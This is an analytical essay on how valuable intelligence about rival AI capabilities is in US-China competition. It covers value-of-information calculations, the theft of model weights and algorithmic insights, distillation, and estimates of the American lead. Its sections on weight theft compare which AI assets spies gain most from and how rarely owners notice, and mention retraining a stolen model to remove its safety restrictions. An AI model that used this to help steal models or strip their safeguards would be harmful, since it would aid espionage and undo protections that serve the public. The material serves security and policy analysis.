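# The value of intelligence on AI capabilities in great-power competition

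## What intelligence on AI is and how its value is calculated

Intelligence on AI capabilities is information about what a rival's artificial intelligence systems can do, how the rival built them and what it will build next. A state or company gathers and analyses this information to support a decision, and that use makes it intelligence. The source may be secret, such as an intercepted message or a recruited employee, or public, such as a research paper. Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist of war, used the word "intelligence" for anything an army knows about its opponent and the opponent's homeland, and called such knowledge "the basis, in short, of our own plans and operations". The American armed forces quote that passage at the start of their *Joint Intelligence Principles*.

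The main competitors in AI are the United States and China. Private companies do most of the work on the most capable systems. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu in China. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by months. The two governments fund, regulate and protect these companies. The United States has restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, and Chinese cities subsidise the computing that local developers buy. Companies hold most of the secrets, but most professional intelligence collectors work for governments, in large services such as the CIA and the National Security Agency in the United States and the Ministry of State Security in China.

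A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Building one takes a great deal of compute, meaning the chips and computing time used to train and run AI models. Training produces the model weights, a file of numbers, often many billions of them. Anyone with the file and enough compute can run the model without knowing how its developers made it. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep those of their strongest models secret. Outsiders can still reproduce some of a secret model's abilities by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. An algorithmic insight is knowledge of a training or design method that gives more capability for the same compute. It may fit on a page or in one engineer's memory, and it can still be useful for the next model when the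 present one is out of date.

### Estimative and acquisitive intelligence

Estimative intelligence is knowledge of what a rival can do or will do. American reconnaissance satellites supplied it during the Cold War. The Department of the Air Force's *Security and Space Reconnaissance* (1967) recorded President Lyndon Johnson's remark about them: "They let me know how many missiles the enemy has." The missile count reduced the guesswork in decisions about American forces, though it did not help the United States build missiles.

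Acquisitive intelligence gives its holder a technique, a design or a model to use. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), Soviet collectors obtained documents on the American F-18 fighter's radar, and Soviet engineers used them as the technical basis for their own radars.

In *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), the economist Jack Hirshleifer drew a similar distinction for information in general, between foreknowledge, such as a correct forecast of next year's weather, and discovery, such as finding the properties of a new alloy. Everyone will see next year's weather eventually, so the forecaster's only advantage is knowing it sooner. But somebody has to research the alloy's properties or, as Hirshleifer added in a footnote, buy or steal the result from someone who has. Intelligence on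 AI fits this distinction closely but imperfectly. A rival's next release will become public, like the weather, but a model the rival keeps for internal use may never do so. A secret training method is a discovery, but other laboratories often rediscover it.

One file can have value both for estimating a rival's capabilities and as an acquisition. A state that steals the weights of a rival's unreleased model can test the model to learn how far the rival has got, and can also use it. A leaked table of the same model's test scores has only estimative value. The distinction matters because an estimate is valuable if it helps its holder choose better among existing options, while an acquisition is valuable if it adds an option or makes one less expensive.

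*Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, describes the release of the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models around the turn of 2025 as a failure of estimative intelligence. It points out that senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise at models that appeared to match leading American ones at far lower cost. Yet Chinese media had profiled the company since 2023, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written about its capabilities, and some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot by the autumn of 2024. Officials could have anticipated the models without stolen secrets. The value of a timely warning cannot be calculated from the article, because it names no decision that officials would have made differently.

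### The value of an estimate

The value of information is the expected payoff with the information minus the best expected payoff without it. In symbols:

Value = Σᵣ P(r) × maxₐ E[u(a) | r] − maxₐ E[u(a)]

Here r ranges over the possible reports, P(r) is the probability of each, a ranges over the available actions and u is the payoff. The first term is the expected payoff from choosing the best action after reading the report, and the second is the expected payoff from the best action chosen without it. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* notes that the usual measure for a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk is expected money gained, while for others analysts use either the expected increase in utility or the most that the person should pay for the information. The example below assumes indifference to risk, so these measures agree.

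Suppose a company has a new model almost ready. It can rush the release or wait and finish its testing and improvements. The right choice depends on how close a rival is. The company believes the rival is close behind with probability 0.4 and far behind with probability 0.6. The payoffs are invented and in arbitrary units.

| | Rival close (0.4) | Rival far behind (0.6) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
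| Rush | 60 | 50 | 54 |
| Wait | 20 | 100 | 68 |

Without further information, the company should wait, which gives an expected payoff of 68. If it had a source that was never wrong, it would rush when the rival is close and get 60, and wait when the rival is far behind and get 100. Its expected payoff would then be 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 100 = 84. Perfect information is therefore worth 84 − 68 = 16, and no source can be worth more than that for this decision.

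Real sources make mistakes, so suppose the company's analysts are right 80 per cent of the time, whether the rival is close or far behind. They will report "close" with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, and after such a report the chance that the rival really is close rises from 0.4 to 0.32 / 0.44, or about 0.73. Rushing then has an expected payoff of about 57.3 and waiting about 41.8, so the company rushes. They will report "far behind" with probability 0.56, after which the chance that the rival is close drops to about 0.14 and waiting is much better, with an expected payoff of about 88.6. Weighting the two payoffs by the probability of each report gives 0.44 × 57.3 + 0.56 × 88.6, or 74.8. A report that is 80 per cent accurate is therefore worth 6.8, well under half the value of perfect information.

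Reports from analysts who are right only 60 per cent of the time have no value to this company. A report of "close" raises its estimate of the chance of a close rival from 0.4 to 0.5, but rushing becomes the better choice only above 5/9, about 0.56, so the company would wait whatever the analysts reported. As Hirshleifer wrote, "Information is of value only if it can affect action." For this company, reports have value only when their accuracy exceeds about 65 per cent, and each ten percentage points above that add 4.6. Even good analysts' reports have no value when the company is already nearly certain. If it had put the chance of a close rival at 0.05, a report of "close" from the 80 per cent analysts would have raised that to only about 0.17, and the company would still have waited. Reports also have no value if the company cannot move its release date.

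Which of two sources is better can depend on the decision, but the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one is at least as good for every decision. Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) uses a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which one experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a decision-maker can attain with it every result attainable with the other. The paper proves that this holds whenever adding random noise to the first experiment can produce the second, and proves the converse for problems with two possible states. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) removed a restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes. The 80 per cent report is more informative than the 60 per cent report in this sense, because a company that holds the first can produce the equivalent of the second by reversing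 it at random one time in three. Nobody therefore has reason to prefer the 60 per cent report, whatever their payoffs.

Many pairs of sources have no such ranking. Suppose an alarmist source never misses a close rival but raises a false alarm about half of the distant ones, while a cautious source never raises a false alarm but misses half of the close ones. With the payoffs in the table, the alarmist source is worth 1 and the cautious source 8. If waiting while a rival is close were disastrous, with a payoff of −100 instead of 20, rushing would become the better blind choice, with an expected payoff of 54. The alarmist source would then be worth 15, because only its all-clear is safe to act on, and the cautious source would be worth nothing. A government that fears being overtaken and a company that fears releasing an unfinished product may thus value the same spy quite differently without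 either being mistaken.

All these figures assume that the company knows how reliable its analysts are. If it believes they are right 80 per cent of the time and acts on every report, but they do no better than a coin toss, it will expect 74.8 and get 61 on average, 7 less than if it had waited without any reports. American officials made a costly error of this kind during the Cold War. A Soviet air display in 1955 made the Soviet jet bomber fleet look larger than it was, the officials came to believe in a "bomber gap", and the US Air Force built its own fleet up to more than 2,500 aircraft before reconnaissance flights had disproved the gap by 1960.

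### The value of an acquisition

The value of a stolen or copied technology is the time and money it saves, minus the cost of collecting it and the cost of absorbing it, which means getting it to work for the acquirer. In a hypothetical case, a developer would need six months and $300 million to find a training method on its own. Its agents can obtain a rival's notes for $40 million, and its engineers then need two months and $80 million to make the method work. After both costs, the theft saves $180 million and four months. If each month is worth $50 million to the developer, the total value is $380 million.

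The value of the same stolen notes depends heavily on what would have happened without the theft. Suppose the rival will publish the method in a month. The developer could then wait and absorb the published version for the same $80 million, so the theft saves one month and costs $40 million, and its value falls from $380 million to $10 million.

The Soviet Union kept accounts of roughly this type. Its Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated weapons production, collected the defence ministries' requests for Western equipment and documents and passed them to the intelligence services. It reported each year on the results, including the rubles saved. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the commission reserved about half a billion rubles a year for collection, and the defence industries recorded savings of 1.4 billion rubles in research costs from 1976 to 1980.

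It is too crude to call the programme a loss because the savings were smaller than five years of the reserve, about 2.5 billion rubles. The reserve was money available for purchases, and the collectors satisfied only about a third of the requests each year. The savings covered only part of the acquisitions, consisted mainly of operating costs such as salaries, and excluded capital costs. Soviet managers also had a motive to exaggerate the savings, although the American analysts thought the totals conservative on balance. The financial figures alone cannot settle whether the programme paid for itself, and the case for it rests heavily on time and on the quality of the weapons.

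Saved time is harder to value. Soviet officials credited the F-18 documents with saving their aviation and radar industries about five years of development and 35 million rubles. Across the programme, Western material shortened research projects by up to two years when they were well advanced and by up to five when they were at an early stage. Yet the Soviet Union still took about as long to field an advanced weapon. Its forces received better weapons, and its researchers had resources left over for other projects. Saving a year at one stage makes a weapon arrive a year earlier only if that stage was delaying the rest. An AI developer that steals a training method but has too few chips to train a larger model may likewise save research time without being able to train that model any sooner.

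Intelligence also loses value when the recipient has difficulty using it. Soviet military research projects used about half of the hardware collected and about a fifth of the documents; the rest cost money to obtain and gave those projects little or no benefit. The American analysts also expected copying to become harder as microchips grew more complex, because an engineer would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, understand how they fitted together and master the manufacturing steps. In AI, the difficulty of using stolen material also depends on its type. Anyone with the compute can run stolen weights, while an algorithmic insight requires engineers who can fit it into a training process different from the one it came from.

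### When information can hurt

A lone decision-maker who weighs evidence correctly never loses, on average, by accepting free information. The action that was best without a report is still available after any report, and always taking it yields the old expected payoff. Choosing again after each report yields at least as much, and yields more if the report might change the choice. QuantEcon's lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains Blackwell's ranking of experiments in the same way, since a better-informed person can always imitate a worse-informed one by ignoring or scrambling the extra information. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the argument back to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, and Frank Ramsey had set it down in an unpublished note, though philosophers usually credit the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1967.

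The guarantee fails once another party reacts to what the decision-maker knows. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) illustrates this with two firms that make the same product at the same cost. They earn equal profits if each chooses its output without seeing the other's choice. If one firm moves first and the other can observe its choice, the first raises its output and the second has to cut back. For example, if the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing, each firm makes 4 units and earns 16 without observation. With observation, the leader makes 6 units and earns 18. The follower's best response is to make 3 units and earn 9, so observing the leader's choice lowers its profit by 7.

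The follower cannot do better by ignoring what it has seen. If it makes 4 units anyway, the price drops to 2 and it earns 8, which is worse still. It is worse off because the leader, knowing that the follower would look, had already chosen a large output to make it produce less. By the same logic, a company or state that commits to an enormous data centre may deter a rival from building, but only if the rival can see the commitment.

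The harm from having information seems to come less from the information itself than from others knowing that the player has it. Neyman (1991) made a similar argument in *The Positive Value of Information*. The familiar examples of harmful information compare two different games, one in which everyone knows that the player is informed and one in which everyone knows that the player is not. When both situations belong to one larger game, and only that player's information improves, the player cannot end up worse off. An intelligence service therefore has a reason to hide the existence of a good source as well as what the source provides. This guarantee is lost when the information is useful only if the rival learns that the service has it, as in deterrence or negotiation.

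Outside such special arrangements, new information can help or hurt any of the players. *'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1997) constructs games in which it helps everyone, games in which it helps only the player who receives it or only the player who does not, and games in which it hurts both. In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, more information cannot hurt the player who receives it. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (2020) derives this result as a corollary. It holds because a player in such a game can secure a certain minimum against any opponent, and extra information does not lower that minimum. Competition between the United States and China is only partly zero-sum. Two companies fighting over one contract are close to a zero-sum game, but two states are not if both would suffer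 from an accident with a hastily released model. Formal race models describe what each state does when it learns of the other's progress.

Information that clearly benefits its holder may be worth little to the two rivals taken together. Hirshleifer showed this with a market in claims to next year's corn. Each person owns claims to 200 units if the harvest is good and to 80 if it is bad. A person who alone knows that the harvest will be good can sell the claims that will prove worthless and buy 133 more units of those that will pay. The prospect of such private knowledge raises the person's expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. If everybody learns the same fact, prices adjust at once, all keep what they had, and expected utility stays at 9.54. The private gain therefore comes entirely at other people's expense. People who dislike risk would pay an informed outsider to stay silent until they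 had finished trading, because an early announcement leaves them no chance to insure one another.

The result is weaker when people can also produce things, because public knowledge then directs investment towards profitable uses. Hirshleifer still concluded that the private reward for information can exceed its value to society, and that individuals then spend too much on getting it. Much of what rival states spend on intelligence about each other fits this pattern. A warning that lets Washington time a release better may hurt Beijing about as much as it helps Washington, but each government has reason to spend up to the full value of its own gain on such warnings.

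## Which information is worth collecting or protecting

Information about AI varies widely in how much it can improve a decision or save its holder time and money. It also varies in what else the holder needs to use it, how soon it goes out of date, and how likely its owner is to notice a theft. Owners notice stolen information less often than stolen goods, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place.

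### Information that a rival can put to use

A thief who takes a model's weights gets the product of its developer's spending on compute, data and research in a single file. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains that the thief then needs only the model's architecture and enough compute to run the model. The architecture is the structure that developers fix before training, and the thief may be able to infer it from the weights. Published estimates suggest that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a model of that class cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that language models process.

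In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee adds that the thief could retrain the model to remove its safety restrictions. Making money from it would be harder, because a state such as Russia has too few chips to sell access to a stolen model more cheaply than OpenAI sells the original. The stolen model would also fall behind newer ones unless the thief could train it further. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development, expects any frontier capability to be widely available in less than a year.

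The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes of storage, so a company has some chance of noticing if someone copies them out. Even so, RAND knew of at least one leading model, and possibly a second, that had leaked beyond recovery. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) relay a more serious, still unconfirmed allegation from company insiders that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to recognize a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on any suspicious public service. This test would not detect a stolen model that a state ran only on its own machines.

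Algorithmic insights are much more varied. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), counts among them techniques for training a model, improving it afterwards and running it efficiently. It cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some insights are tens of thousands of lines of code, and others fit into a few sentences. Size is a poor guide to value, since someone could have learned the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, from a casual conversation.

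An insight can stay valuable for weeks or years, depending on how soon other researchers find it or something better. Whoever obtains it needs compute, data and capable engineers to apply it, but could sell it to someone better equipped. The owner will rarely notice a leak, since a conversation leaves no record. Even bulk copying can go unnoticed for a long time. *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith's 2026 testimony to a congressional committee, describes the case of Leon Ding, a Google engineer who copied over 2,000 pages of internal AI documents while quietly setting up a Chinese company. The thefts took place in 2022 and 2023, prosecutors announced his arrest in 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

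Knowing which methods failed could be very valuable to a rival, but outsiders seldom learn this because papers and products mostly show what worked. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final training runs of released models took only 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The share was 12.3 per cent at Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and 22.6 per cent at its Chinese competitor MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. Much of that work was not wasted, so a rival with a full list of OpenAI's failed methods would have saved less than the roughly $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent outside final training runs. The list would help only a developer about to try the same methods, and it would become less reliable as models grew, because a method that fails in small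 models may work in large ones.

RAND notes that developers scrape much of their training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, and a rival can do the same. A careful selection of data is harder to replace, and so are training environments, which are simulated tasks, such as a software project with automatic tests, in which a model practises and receives a score. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's view that a model usually needs large-scale trial and error of this type to reason well across many settings, and that copying another model's answers is not enough. Stealing a set of environments would save a rival's engineers the work of building them, but training a model in them would still take a great deal of compute. A model also learns little more from an environment once it can solve nearly all the tasks.

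Anyone with access to a model can collect its outputs, which sometimes include reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that a model writes out before it answers. A rival can use these outputs to test the model or to train another one by distillation, which requires a reasonably good model to start from. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition, against 79.8 per cent for R1 itself, but one with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9 per cent. A model's owner sees every request on its own servers but may still fail to tell collectors from customers, especially if the collectors spread their requests over tens of thousands of accounts. In April 2026, the White House said that mainly Chinese groups were doing this.

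### Information about a rival's strength and plans

Counting a rival's chips helps a government estimate how large a model the rival could train. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and attributed 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the best models to training compute. But compute explained only 32 per cent of the differences among all 809 models. Even within one company, after allowing for size and date, models near the top of the range used their compute 41 times as efficiently as models near the bottom. A government that knows a rival's chip stock can judge roughly how capable the rival's best models could become, but it could still be badly wrong about the rival's next model.

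Large computing projects are hard to hide, and some companies publicise them. OpenAI disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, and Epoch AI used it to estimate a total of about 1.7 million chips. Chinese chip stocks are harder to count because some companies use smuggled chips or rent computing power abroad. The figures change over months as new data centres open, and they matter most to officials who decide on export controls. Feith cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the Chinese company Huawei may produce one or two per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

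Chip supply is also a target for acquisitive intelligence. Feith lists the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch machine maker ASML among the companies that China has reason to spy on. These companies' designs and production methods could stay useful for years, but only to someone with the factories, equipment and experienced staff to use them.

The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article, argues that unreleased models are the most valuable targets because they are ahead of everything on sale and may speed up research. Even without the weights, a rival that saw such a model's test results could fix software before the model finds its flaws, or release its own model sooner. Most of this value disappears when the model is released. Getting the results normally requires access to a company's staff or systems,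 but Harris and Harris describe Silicon Valley gossip as "a surprisingly reliable source of information" about coming advances. After interviewing insiders, they concluded in 2025 that Beijing might at times know more about OpenAI's latest work than Washington did, because American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies.

A release date is worth knowing only in advance, and only to a competitor that can still change its plans. Budgets stay informative for longer, perhaps a year, and listed companies have to publish some of them. When MiniMax and Z.ai sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, their filings showed that each had spent between $100 million and $250 million on research compute over a recent twelve-month period. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Hackers have targeted similar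 plans in older industries. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (Tromblay, 2025) describes the Night Dragon campaign, which began in 2008 and targeted American oil companies' bids and the sites they were considering for future operations. Data from at least one company went to China, although the Chinese state's exact role remained unclear.

A list of who works on what is valuable mainly because it leads to other secrets. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in the essay series Situational Awareness (2024) that thousands of people had access to the leading laboratories' most important secrets, but that only dozens in any one laboratory needed the implementation details of a given breakthrough. A collector who knows their names can concentrate on recruiting or hacking them, and the employer learns of a recruitment approach only if the employee reports it. Names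 are easy to find in research papers and on professional networks, and they stay useful until people change jobs. Some specialists identify themselves. Yu Long, who worked for an American defence supplier, applied to China's Thousand Talents recruitment programme in 2013, and the Chinese side asked for documents from that job to support the application. Hiring specialists is more expensive than finding their names. Epoch AI puts junior researchers' pay at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, about twice DeepSeek's rate even after adjusting for price differences.

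Test scores and chip counts show little about how widely a rival's army or factories have adopted AI. A defence planner needs to know which units use it and for what, and a government deciding on industrial subsidies needs similar facts about companies. The Cipher Brief's article states that the Chinese military already uses American open models, but that alone does not show how much its work depends on them. Public figures on commercial use can also mislead. Chinese models are among the most popular on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, but most of Claude's users probably reach it in other ways. Large organisations change slowly, so good information about adoption may stay valid for a year or more. Analysts can get much of it from procurement notices and business surveys, and the armed forces concerned would seldom know that anyone had pieced it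 together.

Nobody has measured how long most of these items stay useful, and the periods in the table are rough estimates.

| Information | Main use | What else the holder needs | Stays useful for | Difficulty of obtaining it | Would the owner notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run, retrain or test the model | Chips to run it | Usually under a year | High, if secret | Possibly, because the file is large |
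| Algorithmic insights | Build better models | Training compute, data, skilled staff | Weeks to years | Varies; many spread through talk and hiring | Rarely |
| Knowledge of failures | Skip costly experiments | A similar research programme | Months to a few years | High; companies seldom publish it | Rarely |
| Training data and environments | Train models and let them practise | Training compute, engineers | Until models master the tasks; longer for good data | Low for public data, high for the rest | Sometimes |
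| Outputs and reasoning traces | Train or test a model | A good base model and compute, for training | Months | Low for models on sale | Often, if it can recognise collectors |
| Compute stocks | Judge what a rival can train; set export controls | A decision that depends on the figure | Months | Low to moderate | Rarely |
| Chip designs and production methods | Make better chips | Factories, equipment, experienced staff | Years | High | Sometimes |
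| Abilities of unreleased models | Prepare a response | Time and means to respond | Until release | Moderate to high | Rarely |
| Release plans and budgets | Time releases and investment | Freedom to change plans | Days to a year | Low for published budgets, high for dates | Rarely |
| Who works on what | Find people to recruit or hack | Money, recruiters or hackers | Until people change jobs | Low | Only if staff report an approach |
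| Military and industrial adoption | Plan forces and industrial policy | Analysts who know the organisations | A year or more | Low for industry, high for the military | Rarely |

### Model weights versus algorithmic insights

RAND concentrated on weights in 2024 because they combine all the expensive ingredients of a model and are easier to protect than the alternatives. Many engineers need to know a model's architecture, and any of them could memorize it, whereas most work with a model does not require anyone to read the full weights. Since only the first reason concerns value, RAND's choice is compatible with insights being worth more than weights to a thief. RAND also acknowledges that other components need protection.

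Aschenbrenner argued in June 2024 that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe behind it would do little for China, whereas stealing the algorithmic insights then under development could be worth as much as having ten to a hundred times more compute. He extrapolated this estimate from algorithms becoming about three times as efficient each year, at a time when the leading companies had stopped publishing their advances. He expected those companies to be years ahead of their Chinese rivals if they kept their secrets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar point in March 2025 when he spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*. If $100 million is what such a secret cost to discover, stealing it is worth far less to a thief who would soon have learned it anyway.

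Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain the difference between weights and insights using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers that score well. A rival that had stolen this method before its publication would have had no new model to run, but it could have made every language model it trained afterwards more useful. An insight can improve several generations of models if its holder has the resources to train them, whereas weights provide only one model.

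That advantage lasts only while others lack the insight, and many insights seem to spread quickly. Several developers had reasoning models of their own soon after OpenAI released the first, o1, in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute used for o1, although its figure for o1 is speculative. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. People also change employers constantly and take secrets with them, as Brundage observes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. Aschenbrenner correctly predicted that a major new technique would soon reach Chinese companies. But if they could work it out from public information and their own experiments, stealing it would have saved them only months.

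Compute also limits the value of information about techniques. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, the training compute of the top models rose nearly 5,000-fold. Techniques that spread across the whole field gave the equivalent of a 7.5-fold increase, and even the most efficient company had only about a 61-fold advantage over small developers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) traced the sources of efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023. Measured on a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of the gains they could reconstruct came from two changes that researchers had published: the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of its training data.

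The transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grew with scale, from about 8 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a higher one. A thief with little compute would therefore have gained less from stealing the transformer than a thief with a lot. These figures come from experiments on very small models, with at most 29 million parameters, so applying them to frontier models is an extrapolation.

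Secret techniques may still be important at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues calculated each model's compute from its size and the amount of training data, which leaves out the experiments that produced the recipe. On Denain and Wu's figures, the three companies spent about three to nine times as much on everything other than the final run as on the run itself. A stolen recipe could save part of that spending even if compute perfectly explained the finished model's score. The main test Mertens and colleagues used, MMLU-Pro, covers a broad range of subjects, and company-specific technique counted for somewhat more on a test of difficult mathematics. Their data also end in March 2025, when reasoning models were still new.

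The balance shifts towards weights when a model can do AI research, because whoever steals it can use it to find new insights. In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected this within a few years, and much of it has already happened. Insiders told Harris and Harris that by February 2025 AI was writing as much as half of the code in their laboratories. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) takes its figure from a securities filing. Banerjee imagines an internal model that makes research five times faster, which a country that had fallen behind could steal to speed up its own work. The gain would be smaller if researchers had to wait for chips to run their experiments.

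The choice between weights and insights is also less clear-cut for a real thief. Weights reveal some of the techniques behind them, and Banerjee thinks that an attacker able to steal a model has probably taken many of the company's other secrets. Weights are clearly worth more to a criminal group or small state that wants a capable system immediately and cannot train one. A large Chinese developer with its own models and researchers would probably gain more from insights than from the weights of a model already on sale, particularly since the best open models are only months behind. However, if the model was unreleased and could speed up research, its weights might well be worth more.

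### Why followers and leaders value the same item differently

The follower usually gains more from a theft because it starts with less. Its engineers would learn a great deal from the leader's weights, while the leader would get only a model weaker than its own by stealing the follower's. The leader often would not need to steal them, since DeepSeek and Alibaba publish many of theirs. The follower can also gain just by learning that something works. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile: once one laboratory has succeeded, others know the effort is worthwhile and put more people on it.

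If followers can skip the leader's dead ends, they should use a larger share of their research compute for final training runs. MiniMax used 22.6 per cent and OpenAI 9.6 per cent, which fits that prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3 per cent hardly does. Denain and Wu acknowledge that three companies are too few to settle the matter. Mertens and colleagues provide better evidence, from models that need less compute. In their data, the compute major developers needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, and proprietary and shared techniques contributed about equally. A stolen technique is therefore likely to help a company building small, efficient models more than one trying to set a record.

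However, stolen techniques cannot easily make up for a large difference in compute. Suppose that the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower has 10, and that a new technique triples what each can do with a unit. If only the leader has the technique, its lead grows from 10 times to 30 times. If the follower steals it, the lead returns to 10 times. If the follower discovers the technique instead, the lead shrinks to about 3 times, but returns to 10 times once the leader copies it. The leader then gains the equivalent of 200 units from the technique, while the follower gained only 20. If the technique's benefit grows with scale, as the transformer's does, the leader would end up further ahead than it was before the discovery.

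The gap in the example is realistic. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI doubts that copied techniques could make up for such a difference, partly because a company that learned everything about a new model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own. It thinks training on a rival's outputs could narrow the gap several-fold, though probably not close it.

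Leaders therefore have good reason to study the companies that trail them. Scarce compute encourages followers to look for ways to use less of it, and DeepSeek found several, including a method that reduces the memory a model needs while it processes long texts. A leader can apply such methods to a much larger stock of chips. Watching a follower also helps the leader estimate how soon it must release its next model, and sometimes provides evidence that its secrets have leaked, though this evidence can be ambiguous. The testing company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identified itself as Claude, which might mean that Z.ai had trained it on Claude's outputs, or only that its training data included web pages written by Claude.

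Leaders can also misjudge a follower's resources if they read its announcements carelessly. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million, and noted that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Outside analysts have estimated that the company spent well over $500 million on hardware. An American official who mistook the smaller figure for the full cost could have concluded that export controls on chips hardly mattered.

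## How a lead of months changes the value

How long a stolen secret stays useful depends on how soon the thief would have had it anyway. The usual evidence is the gap between the best American and Chinese models, which most published estimates put at about three to ten months.

### Measuring the American lead

Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measures the gap on a given day by how long ago the leading American model last scored about the same as the best Chinese model, or lower. Between 2023 and the turn of 2026, the gap averaged seven months. It was widest, at 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, and it never fell below four months.

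In April 2026 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's new model V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, in fields from mathematics to hacking. CAISI estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from which models succeed at which tasks. CAISI found that V4 Pro was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

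DeepSeek gave a lower estimate in its technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, putting V4 about three to six months behind the best models. On standard reasoning tests, V4 scored above GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro but slightly below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, considers this broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* says the model felt further behind than DeepSeek admitted. DeepSeek's figure is probably on the low side, since developers have good reason to flatter their own models.

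In July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 convinced some observers that China had closed the gap with American AI. Until then, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that the lead was six to twelve months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a lag of six to eight months. But *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* points out that K3's early, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. According to NIST, the American standards institute that houses CAISI, K3 also never reached the most serious outcome in one set of hacking tasks, full control of the target, in 41 attempts, whereas the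 strongest models did so in about 20.

*中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu, reports that American models held all of the top ten places on the independent Artificial Analysis index on 8 December 2026. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 points, 18 fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In January the best Chinese model had trailed by only 4 points. Part of the increase may come from changes to the index, which now gives more weight to unpublished questions and complex tasks. But the lead also grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, after a series of American releases.

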